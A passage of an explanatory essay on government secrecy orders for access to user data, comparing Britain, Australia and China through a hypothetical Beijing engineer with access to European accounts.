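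Secrecy can be nearly as strict in Britain. In early 2025 the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple could not lawfully confirm the order. The company instead withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. The government also wanted to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but in April 2025 a tribunal ruled that the public could know the basic facts, a ruling with no known equivalent in China.

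None of these foreign laws gives an employee a clear right to refuse on grounds of conscience. When Australia passed its law in 2018, programmers feared that an agency could order an individual to weaken a product without telling the employer, and the government replied that it would serve notices on companies. An engineer in Sydney who objects may still have to do the work or give up the job. But the employer can contest the notice before someone outside the agency, and the engineer can leave the country without the security services' permission.

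### An engineer in Beijing with access to European data

Suppose an engineer in Beijing maintains the recommendation system of a Chinese-owned app and can open European accounts remotely. If state security officers asked for a user's private messages as part of an espionage inquiry, the company would have little legal basis for refusing, since its staff can retrieve them.

A month later the Irish regulator asks the company whether any Chinese authority has sought European data. The engineer knows that one has but must keep the inquiry secret. The regulator investigates and fines companies, so sending it a copy of the request could also break the Data Security Law's ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement without approval. If the company replies that it has received no requests, the regulator cannot tell whether this is true, so it has good reason to examine who has access to the data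 rather than rely on the company's assurances.

An engineer has more influence before intelligence officers arrive. The engineer can argue for removing Beijing's access to European messages on ordinary privacy and security grounds, without mentioning the intelligence services. If the company agrees and keeps control of the system in Europe, the engineer has nothing to hand over and no order to refuse. The officers could still press the company to restore access, but that would take longer, involve more people and leave traces that European staff might notice.
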